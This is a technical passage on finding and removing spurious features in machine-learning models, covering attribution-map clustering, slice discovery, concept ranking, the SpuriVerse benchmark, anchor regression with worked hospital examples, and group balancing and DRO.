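In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a spurious feature used by a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", but had almost no effect on a neural network that was about as accurate on the same benchmark.

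The same approach works for models that answer questions about pictures. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) altered the context around objects and found that nearly all the models it tested were vulnerable to spurious correlations. Some newer models were more susceptible than older ones, although they did better on general benchmarks.

An edit can change a model's answer because it looks unnatural, so the test needs a control. If drawing a chest tube changes 30% of the model's answers and drawing a similar line outside the body changes 7%, only about 23 percentage points are due to the tube.

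A swap can also make a model look safer than it is. In the five-cue Gaussian example, swapping the cues one at a time reveals only five minor problems, but reversing all five together ruins the model. Cues that are likely to fail together should therefore also be swapped together.

### Several environments

An engineer with data from several hospitals, cameras or years can measure how a feature relates to the label in each one. If the relation varies between them by more than sampling error would explain, the feature may be spurious.

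A spurious feature's regression coefficient can differ very little between training environments. In the numerical example by Arjovsky and colleagues, a regression of Y on the core feature X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while a regression on the spurious feature X₂ alone gives 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other. This difference reaches twice its standard error at about 500 examples per environment.

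The test can also wrongly flag a core feature as spurious. Suppose a sign of a disease appears in 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 64% of those with the sign are sick. At one where 30% have the disease, the figure is 87%. The figures differ only because the disease is more common at the second hospital. Weighting the data so that each label is equally common at every hospital removes this effect.

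A cue passes the test if it has the same relation to the label in every environment. If every hospital in the dataset treats collapsed lungs with a tube before taking the X-ray, the tube will look as stable as the collapse itself. Adding more hospitals that do the same provides no further evidence about the tube. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) add in *The Clever Hans Mirage* that the danger is greatest when all the data come from a single source.

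This test also examines only the data, so it can identify an unstable feature that the model ignores. A swap is still needed to find out whether the model uses the feature.

### Clusters of attribution maps

An engineer who has no attribute labels, suspected feature or separate environments can start with attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to calculate them. It works backwards from the model's output, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output.

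One map explains one answer, and nobody can look through thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps. The engineer calculates a map for every image of a class, usually shrinks the maps, and measures the similarity of each pair of neighbouring maps hᵢ and hⱼ, for instance by

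exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar. A clustering algorithm then divides the maps into groups, and a person looks at a few from each.

For the horse pictures, this produced four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. SpRAy also exposed a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

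Someone still has to decide which clusters are a problem. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) partly automates this by scoring how sharply the clusters in each class separate, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes. But a sharp separation can be harmless, as when a class contains both front and side views. And if a cue is present in every image of a class, it may not form a separate cluster.

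Attribution maps also show which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which property of those parts matters. A highlighted patch of skin could matter for its colour, its texture or a mark on it, and a map can't single out overall brightness because it has no specific location. Maps from deeper layers can help separate cues that overlap in the image. Even so, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with very small minority groups.

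### Failing slices

A slice is a group of similar examples on which the model does unusually badly. To find slices, an engineer needs correct labels but no list of attributes. The engineer usually runs the model on labelled validation data, represents each example by a network's internal features, clusters the examples, and examines the clusters with the most errors.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods. GEORGE reduces the features to two dimensions and clusters the examples within each class. Spotlight looks for dense regions where the loss is high. Domino uses CLIP's representation of images and text to group examples with similar errors and then find a phrase that matches each group.

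The phrase can give the wrong cause for the failure, because it comes from CLIP and not from the model under study. For a slice of dark photographs of birds on beaches, the phrase might be "birds on a beach" even though the model failed because of the poor light. An engineer who then collected well-lit beach pictures would not fix the problem.

CB-SLICE doesn't need an outside model, but it works only for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "dark skin" and then predict the label from those concepts. It changes each predicted concept to find those that most affect the label. It then clusters the errors by these concepts and names each cluster by the concepts that most determine which examples belong to it. Konforti and colleagues report that it recovered known biases better than earlier methods, but its explanations can use only the concepts on the model's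 list.

With many clusters, some will have high error by chance, so a high-error cluster needs to be checked on new examples. OODSelect also finds groups of examples, but it does not identify the spurious feature.

### Visual concept ranking

Concept methods start from a list of words and estimate how much each one matters to the model. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, can test tens of thousands of words at once, including the 20,000 most common in English. The method, VCR, examines models that take pictures and text as input and answer in text. It has four steps:

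1. CLIP scores how well each word matches each picture, so nobody has to label anything.
2. For each word, a regularised linear regression predicts these scores from the internal activations of the model under study. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v for the concept.
3. The sensitivity to the concept is the average over pictures of ∇S · v, where S is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the activations. A positive value means that moving the activations towards the concept makes the answer more likely.
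4. Repeating the process on resampled pictures shows which sensitivities differ reliably from zero. With 20,000 words, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on simple drawings, where they could measure the true effect of a feature by changing it. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. Across all conditions, the correlation between VCR's sensitivities and the true effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but VCR failed on the two that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom), for which attribution maps are a better choice.

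They then tested whether VCR could separate the concepts a model uses from those that merely accompany its answers. In each case, one feature correlated positively with the label throughout. The other had a correlation of −0.8 with the label in training, so the model learned to treat it as evidence against the label, but the correlation was positive in the pictures used for the audit. VCR identified the direction of this second feature's effect on the model's answers in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated CLIP's scores with those answers. For the first feature, both methods were right at least 98% of the time.

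A feature's correlation with a model's score can have the opposite sign from its effect on the score. Suppose the score is 2A − B, where A is the reliable feature, B is the reversed one, and each is equally often +1 or −1. Raising B while A stays fixed always lowers the score. But if A and B have a correlation of ρ in the audit pictures, the covariance of the score with B is 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.8 this is +0.6, so B appears to raise the score, because it usually has the same value as A.

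The test checks only the direction of an effect, which a random guess would get right half the time. The drawings are also much simpler than medical photographs. For two pairs, the researchers replaced the names they had first expected to use. For example, they called hollow shapes "loops". An engineer who doesn't know the answer in advance may not think of the right word.

Concept names were also misleading in the medical tests. For photographs of skin lesions, the concepts that made "malignant" more likely included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The pictures that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Janizek and colleagues confirmed the ink's effect by adding purple dots to generated pictures of skin. In OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" for darker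 skin whether or not the prompt contained example cases, but for lighter skin only when it contained none. The findings of an audit with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

VCR needs access to a model's gradients, so outsiders cannot apply it to commercial models that they can only query.

### Other concept methods

Two other concept methods from 2026 need less human inspection. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a vision model relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in a broad collection of images. It found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. The method is likely to miss cues that often appear with a class in real photographs. For example, grass appears with cows in most collections, so the method would probably not flag a model's reliance on it.

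*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines models that rank images by how well they match a text query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes mentioned. The method then compares how often each object or attribute appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole set. For the query "good", for example, one model ranked smiling faces too highly.

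The captions can contain mistakes without reversing the result. If the captioner mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12 points. This calculation assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rates among the top-ranked images as elsewhere, which may not hold if the captioner shares the ranking model's biases.

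Parent and colleagues checked 15 associations on a second set of faces, and 14 kept their direction. This suggests that they were not peculiar to one dataset, but it does not show that the models use those attributes. The comparison relies on correlation, the kind of evidence that led to wrong results from the simpler method in the VCR test. Changing only the smile in an image would provide better evidence.

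### SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, combined a search through real errors with cue swapping. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then judged that a spurious cue could explain 1,717 of these errors and proposed a cue for each. Human reviewers accepted 194 of the 1,717. A typical cue is an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is visible.

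For each of the 194 cues, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a cue if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures that included it. This left 124 cues, each with one original question and ten generated ones.

With only ten pictures of each kind, a model that was right half the time on both kinds, unaffected by the cue, would still pass the 30-point test about 13% of the time. With three such models answering independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. The human review makes false cases less likely, but some of the 124 may be due to chance.

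In the June 2025 preprint, the best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the original questions. In the final conference version, the best score was 35.0%. Both scores are below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored 68 to 85%.

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-4o scored only 17%, but it had already got every original question wrong. The other models' results are more informative because they suggest that many of the same cues mislead models from different companies. The results don't show how often this happens in normal use. The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, and the strict filters will have removed some genuine cases.

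Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the generated pictures for some of the cues and tested them on cues left out of the fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the original questions for the left-out cues and on ordinary questions.

| Model and training | Unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
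| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading cues and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading cues and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore shortcuts in general and attend to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is wrong in every SpuriVerse case but usually right elsewhere. That would also explain why they lost accuracy on ordinary questions.

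The position of the answers may also have contributed to the gain from fine-tuning. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B was correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. A fine-tuned model could learn to choose B every time and score over 60% without using the image. Testing the fine-tuned models with the options shuffled would show how much of the gain remains.

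Ye and colleagues shuffled the options in their own tests on about 1,200 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5% when it answered directly, 47.4% when it reasoned step by step, and 53.8% when a separate language model, which could not see the picture, worked out the answer by asking Qwen simple factual questions. Judging by its size, the test probably consisted mainly of the generated pictures, so these scores are not comparable with the 35.0%.

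*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.8% on MM-SpuBench, a related benchmark, and 88.7% after unlearning. But the questions in MM-SpuBench are about which feature best identifies an object, and as Yang and colleagues point out, a model may name one feature and use another. None of these scores shows how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

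### Features that fail only under a harsher shift

Group tables and slice methods tend to miss a spurious feature that still predicts the label in the data being examined, because it causes few errors there. In the single-cue Gaussian example, the cue still improves accuracy after losing half its strength, so examining the errors would give little reason to distrust it. Comparing environments also helps little if they differ only mildly.

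Attribution and concept methods measure what a model uses, so they can detect a feature while it still predicts the label, but they don't show whether it will keep doing so. For example, Li and colleagues' digit classifiers relied on local details that later failed under noise, and a person looking at clean images would have had no reason to object to those details.

The engineer should therefore start with every feature the model relies on heavily, including those that currently help. The feature-strength scores described earlier may suggest where to look first. For each feature, the engineer should ask what could weaken, remove or reverse it in use. For example, new scanners could remove a hospital's marker, and a change in treatment could reverse what a tube indicates. The test should then change the feature in steps until it is weakened, removed or reversed to that extent, both alone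 and together with any other features the same event would affect.

*GH-ESD* (2025) gives a way to analyse such a test. It scores how strongly each example meets a suspected condition, from 0 to 1, and looks for errors that increase with the score. The scores distinguish intermediate cases that a yes-or-no grouping would merge.

Recording the model's score as well as its answers also helps, because the score can change a lot before any answer does. In the Gaussian example, halving the cue lowers the average score for a +1 example from 5 to 3. Fully reversing the cue is a change four times as large, so linear extrapolation from the fall in score predicts an average of −3, which corresponds to the true accuracy after the reversal. Extrapolating from the loss of accuracy in the same way would greatly underestimate the damage. Real networks are not linear, so measuring the fall in score under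 a mild change cannot replace the harsh test, but it can help decide which features to test first.

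## Choosing whether to keep, down-weight or drop a feature

Dropping a spurious feature protects a model if the feature later makes its predictions worse, but it also discards any predictive value the feature still has. In the single-cue Gaussian example, the model that used the cue remained more accurate than the core-only model until the cue had lost more than two thirds of its strength. Whether to keep a feature therefore depends on how severe a shift the engineer expects. The engineer can also give the feature less weight or wait for data from the new conditions before deciding.

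### The price of removal

In Nastl and Hardt's tabular study, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, models with only causal features were less accurate than models with all features. They also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Machlanski and colleagues object that the study did not check whether the causal features were stable before including them, so it is mainly a warning against choosing features by causal reasoning alone.

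Removing a feature can also change how a model uses the remaining ones. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removal can lower accuracy even when each label occurs equally often with each value of the spurious feature. This happens because a model with more parameters than training examples can fit the same data in many ways.

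A small regression shows how dropping a cue can increase error. Suppose the label is z₁ + z₂, a cue also equals z₁ + z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 on z₁ and 0.5 on the cue. For a new example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, the true label is 1 and the model predicts 0.5. Without the cue, the model puts all its weight on z₁ and predicts 0. If the data contained two identical cues, dropping one would raise the weight on the other from a third to a half. Khani and Liang likewise found that removing one spurious feature can make a model more vulnerable to others.

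### Anchor regression

Anchor regression reduces the weight on unstable features by an amount that depends on the size of the shift the engineer wants to withstand. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, assume a linear model of the features X, the target Y and any hidden variables H:

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

The matrix B describes how these variables affect one another, and ε is noise. The anchor A marks the environment, such as the hospital or the year, and none of the other variables influences it. The matrix M determines which variables the anchor shifts and how far. A new environment replaces MA with another shift v and leaves B and the noise unchanged.

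For a set of weights b, the prediction error is r = Y − Xb. Write r_A for the part of the error that the anchor predicts. If the anchor is a list of hospitals, r_A is the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

average of (r − r_A)² + γ × average of r_A².

A larger γ puts a higher penalty on errors that differ systematically between environments.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any b, this quantity equals the worst average squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

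vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The condition allows shifts only in directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and limits their squared size to γ times the training level. Minimising the objective therefore minimises the worst error over those shifts. Setting γ = 100 protects against shifts up to ten times as large as those in training, because γ limits the squared size.

At γ = 1 the two parts of the objective add up to the average squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation in the features that comes from the anchor. If the anchor affects the target only through the features, instrumental-variable regression gives the causal weights.

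### A worked example with hospitals

One can read a numerical example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues as a problem about hospitals. Let X be the dose of a treatment, Y the length of a patient's stay and H the severity of the illness, which nobody records. All are measured relative to their averages. Half of the hospitals prescribe generously (A = 1) and half sparingly (A = −1), and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

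where H and both noise terms have variance 1. Each unit of treatment lengthens the stay by one unit. Sicker patients also receive more treatment, so a high dose predicts a longer stay than the treatment itself causes.

Suppose a new hospital prescribes t units more than average. A model with weight b on the dose then has the average squared error

(b − 1)²t² + (3 − b)² + (b − 1)² + 1.

The anchor objective is the same expression with γ in place of t². Since the error grows with t², the objective is the worst error for any t² up to γ, as the theorem states. The best weight is

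b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| γ | Weight on dose | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 (as in training) | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 5.33 |
| Unlimited (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal weight gives the same error at every hospital, but at hospitals like those in training, that error is 36% higher than with least squares. Least squares has a lower error than the causal weight until the shift is twice as large as in training. The compromise at γ = 5 has a lower error than the causal weight until t reaches about 3.5.

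### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers changes in averages and added noise, but not changes in the relations between variables. In the single-cue Gaussian example, the shift changes how the cue depends on the label, so no value of γ guarantees protection against it.

The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. If a new hospital prescribes normally but admits sicker patients, so that H rises by t, the error grows by (3 − b)²t², which is 1.78t² for least squares and 4t² for the causal weight. The dose is a useful signal of severity here, so reducing its weight increases the error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar case in which the direct causal effect predicts worse than least squares at every strength of shift.

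The protection also weakens when the anchor can be observed only through noisy measurements, a case Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) study in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*. With one anchor and one measurement, the limit on the squared shift falls from γ to 1 + (γ − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the anchor. At γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the limit falls from 5 to 3. Two measurements with independent noise are enough to restore the full guarantee.

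### Intensive-care data

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. The paper also presents a decision-tree version, which lacks the linear model's guarantee. That version reduced squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by around 1% for four of the databases and around 3% for a children's hospital in China.

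These gains are larger than they look. For several databases, Londschien and colleagues found that anchor regression roughly doubled the number of local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own.

However, these are the gains at the best value of γ, which an engineer would not know in advance. Choosing γ by leaving out one database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4. That was reasonable for hospitals like those in training but too low for the most dissimilar ones, because this procedure measures only the shifts between the training hospitals. Choosing γ from the expected size of the shift is also difficult because, in the linear models, making the ordinary penalty on large weights ten times as strong reduced the best γ about tenfold.

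### Reading the cue's strength from unlabelled data

An engineer can sometimes use unlabelled data from the new conditions to measure how a cue has changed. In the single-cue Gaussian example, the covariance between the core feature and the cue equals the cue's strength a, because the two features are related only through the label. An estimate of a from 1,000 new examples has a standard error of about 0.02 near the crossing point of 0.31. The engineer could drop the cue if a is below that point, or set the cue's weight to the best value, 4a. The second option would give a fully reversed cue a weight of −4 and return accuracy to 98.7%.

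Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed this idea into a method called Stable Feature Boosting. It first learns a classifier that uses only stable features, then uses that classifier to give the new data provisional labels. A second classifier learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features. Its probabilities need correcting, because some provisional labels are wrong:

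P(Y = 1 | cue) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | cue) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Here Ŷ is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies on the two classes. The method can estimate these accuracies without true labels. The final prediction adds the log-odds from the two classifiers and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time. In the theory, each provisional label is drawn at random according to that classifier's probabilities, so the labels are right in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Suppose only 10% of red images in the new data have the label 1. Then 40% of red images get the provisional label 1, and the formula converts this 40% back to the true 10%. The final classifier can then use the reversed relationship between colour and label.

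On the reversed test data, the method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for its stable classifier alone and 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data. It also beat its stable classifier by about 2 to 3 points on all four parts of PACS. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, all the methods performed about the same after proper tuning.

The guarantee requires a stable classifier that is better than chance and gives accurate probabilities. The stable and unstable features must also be independent once the label is known. If the cue merely duplicates the shape classifier's answer, the formula gives a probability of 150%, which the method cuts to 100%, although the cue is right only 75% of the time. The method still scored 88.6% on one synthetic dataset that broke the independence condition, but Eastwood and colleagues don't yet know which weaker condition would be enough.

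### Environment-adaptive covariate selection

In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) adapt only the choice of features. In their main example, the target equals C₁ + C₂ plus noise, but the engineer can observe only C₂ and a proxy X, which equals C₁ − C₂ plus noise. A causal rule would drop the proxy because it has no effect on the target, even though it is the only source of information about C₁.

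Suppose every term has variance 1 in training, which gives X a weight of 0.5. If the noise in X later has variance q, the model's squared error is 1.25 + 0.25q, compared with 2 for a model that uses C₂ alone, so keeping X is better while q is below 3. The engineer can't observe this noise directly, but can decide whether to keep X from unlabelled inputs alone, because the variance of X minus the variance of C₂ is 1 + q.

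The method learns such rules from several training environments. It fits one predictor to the pooled data for each candidate set of features and records each predictor's error in every environment. It also summarises each environment's inputs, for instance by their standard deviations and correlations. A selector, such as a small decision tree, then learns to choose a predictor based on the summary. In a new environment, the selector needs only a batch of unlabelled inputs to make this choice.

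The table gives average squared errors in a simulation and on two real datasets. The contextual predictor is a more flexible alternative that lets every weight vary with the summary.

| Method | Simulation | Bike rentals by day | Income by US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all features | 2.29 | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Causal feature only | 3.38 | – | – |
| Anchor regression | – | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
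| Adaptive selection | 2.11 | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 1.81 | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Adaptive selection beat every fixed choice, although the differences on the income data are small compared with the variation between groups of states. But in the simulation, when there were few training environments and the training targets were very noisy, it did worse than always keeping the proxy (2.80 against 2.49). Adaptive selection also can't learn when to drop a proxy if no training environment disrupts that proxy.

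The contextual predictor was more accurate in all three columns but less robust. Adding eight irrelevant features to the simulation raised its error to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for adaptive selection. When both methods used a fixed summary of the income data, the contextual predictor's error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, so the predictor had to extrapolate its weights.

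### Shifts that look identical

Some shifts leave the same trace in the inputs but call for opposite choices. In Zuo and Wang's example, extra noise in the hidden cause C₁ and extra noise in the proxy X both raise the variance of X and change nothing else that the engineer can observe. With an extra variance of 8 and a weight of 0.5 on X, the errors are:

| Source of the extra variance | Keep the proxy | Drop the proxy |
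|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause C₁ | 3.5 | 10 |
| Proxy X | 3.5 | 2 |

The engineer should keep the proxy in the first case and drop it in the second, but no amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies. A change in the average of C₁ creates the same problem, because it looks like a change in the average of X. The contextual predictor has this limitation too. To tell the cases apart, the engineer needs labels or outside knowledge, such as a record that the hospital recalibrated the instrument that measures X.

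### A decision rule

Before applying any rule, the engineer should find out how many labels from the new conditions are available. Londschien and colleagues found that for most of their main databases, data from other hospitals were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For some predictions at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. A hospital that unusual should collect its own labels and refit the model before considering γ.

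**If the severity of the shift is known,** the engineer should compare the model with the feature, without it and with a reduced weight at that severity, and choose the one with the lowest error. Oberst and colleagues adapted anchor regression to shifts whose mean and variance are known. They tested it on air pollution in five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and giving the method the mean and variance of the temperature in the fourth. In the nine of 20 tests where cross-validation favoured some protection, it reduced the average squared error from 0.537 to 0.525 and beat least squares in eight. In simulations, however, it did worse than least squares when the expected shift did not happen.

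**If the engineer knows only an upper bound on the severity,** they should minimise the worst error within that bound. In the hospital example, a bound of three times the training shift gives γ = 9 and a weight of 1.18. The worst error with this weight is 4.64, compared with 5.00 for the causal weight and 7.22 for least squares. Neural networks have no such formula, so the engineer can test each candidate at several severities up to the bound and choose the one whose highest error is lowest.

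**If the severity is unknown,** the engineer can adapt the model to unlabelled data, as long as it has a reliable core feature and nobody expects a shift that the inputs would disguise. Otherwise the choice depends on how likely the cue is to fail and how much harm that would do. In the single-cue Gaussian example, dropping the cue gives higher expected accuracy if the chance of a complete reversal is above 16%, the same figure as the break-even share of reversed examples. If a single reversal would be unacceptable, the engineer should drop the cue at a much lower probability. In a table, that can mean deleting a column. An image model has no such column, so methods such as invariant risk minimisation and group DRO try to train the model not to rely on the cue.

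## Removing reliance on spurious features

To make an image model stop using a spurious cue, an engineer has to change the training data, the training objective or part of the trained network. With a language model, it sometimes also helps to name the feature it should use in the prompt. All of these methods need information that distinguishes the cue from the core feature, such as group labels, several environments or a record of the model's errors. They tend to fail when conditions change in a way that this information did not cover.

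### Balancing the groups

A cue stops predicting the label in training if every combination of label and cue is equally common. The simplest way to arrange this is to discard examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. In Waterbirds, this means keeping 56 images from each group:

| Group | Training images | Images kept | Weight if all are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.34 |
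| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 56 | 1.1 |
| All | 4,795 | 224 | |

Only 4.7% of the images remain, but the background matches the bird in 50% of them instead of 95%. The alternative is to keep every image and multiply its loss by the weight in the last column, so each group contributes equally. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

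*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared both versions of balancing with more specialised methods. Balancing did as well as the best of them, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them, so an engineer who can get only a few should probably put them in the validation set.

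*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding 95% of the data can lower the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, that is, when extreme examples are fairly common. The reason is similar to geometric skew. A larger group usually contains harder examples, so making the groups equal in size makes their hardest examples about equally hard.

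Reweighting, like duplicating examples, can change the statistical skew but not the max-margin classifier, so the example weights can end up having little effect on a network trained until it fits every example. Reweighting can also overcorrect. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled each group equally often, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 88.0%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often accompany contradictions, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised the rarest group.

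Balancing affects only the cues that someone has recorded. If Waterbirds is balanced by background, any other cue can stay correlated with the label. Balancing many cues at once soon becomes impossible, because each one multiplies the number of groups. If a group has no examples, resampling and reweighting can't balance it.

### Replacing backgrounds

Image generators can supply the missing combinations. In July 2026, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a method with four steps:

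1. A detector finds the labelled object in each training picture, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. An image generator paints four new backgrounds around the object. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
3. A network pretrained on ImageNet learns to represent two versions of the same object similarly.
4. The researchers fine-tune the network to predict the label, first with balanced groups and then with group DRO, which the next part explains.

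The loss in the third step, for one picture, is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)],

where s⁺ is its similarity to the other version of the same object, the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, and τ is 0.2. Suppose the batch contains just one unrelated picture. If the similarities are 0.9 for the same object and 0.5 for the unrelated picture, the loss is 0.13. If they are the other way round, it is 2.13. A network that mainly represented backgrounds would find a gull on a lake more similar to a duck on a lake than to the same gull in a forest, so its loss would be high.

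The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Last-layer retraining, described below, is included for comparison.

| Dataset | Test pictures | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Background replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Both backgrounds equally common for each kind of bird | 70.8% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs on shelves, a new context | 61.3% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
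| NICO++ | Foxes and wolves in autumn or dim light, both new | 74.9% | 87.3% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the lead over last-layer retraining is smaller than the variation between runs. The lead on MetaShift is much larger, but an older method that recombines parts of existing pictures reached 78.3% there, which leaves a gap of 3.4 points. That gap amounts to fewer than ten pictures, because the two test groups contain 201 and 259 pictures. For MetaShift and NICO++, the validation pictures also came from the same new contexts as the test pictures, and an engineer preparing for an unknown context would not have pictures from it.

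The generated pictures may not have helped much by themselves. Without the third step, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for ordinary group DRO without generated pictures. Accuracy fell furthest, to 85.8%, when they fine-tuned without lower learning rates for the earlier layers.

According to the paper, each generated picture belongs to the group of its new background, which should increase the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 2,200. But the paper's table gives 280, exactly five times the original number, as if each generated picture had stayed in its source picture's group. If the training used those groups, group DRO treated many waterbirds on water as waterbirds on land.

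Replacing the background helps only if the cue is in the background. A chest tube or a dermatologist's ink mark lies on the part of the picture that the method keeps. The method also drops any picture in which the detector can't find the object, and these could be the most useful ones for the classifier, such as pictures of well-camouflaged animals.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

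Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the objective instead of the data. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the version by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts the weights gradually. After each batch,

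q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ q_h exp(η L_h),

where the sum runs over all groups h and η sets the speed. The model then takes a training step on the weighted loss.

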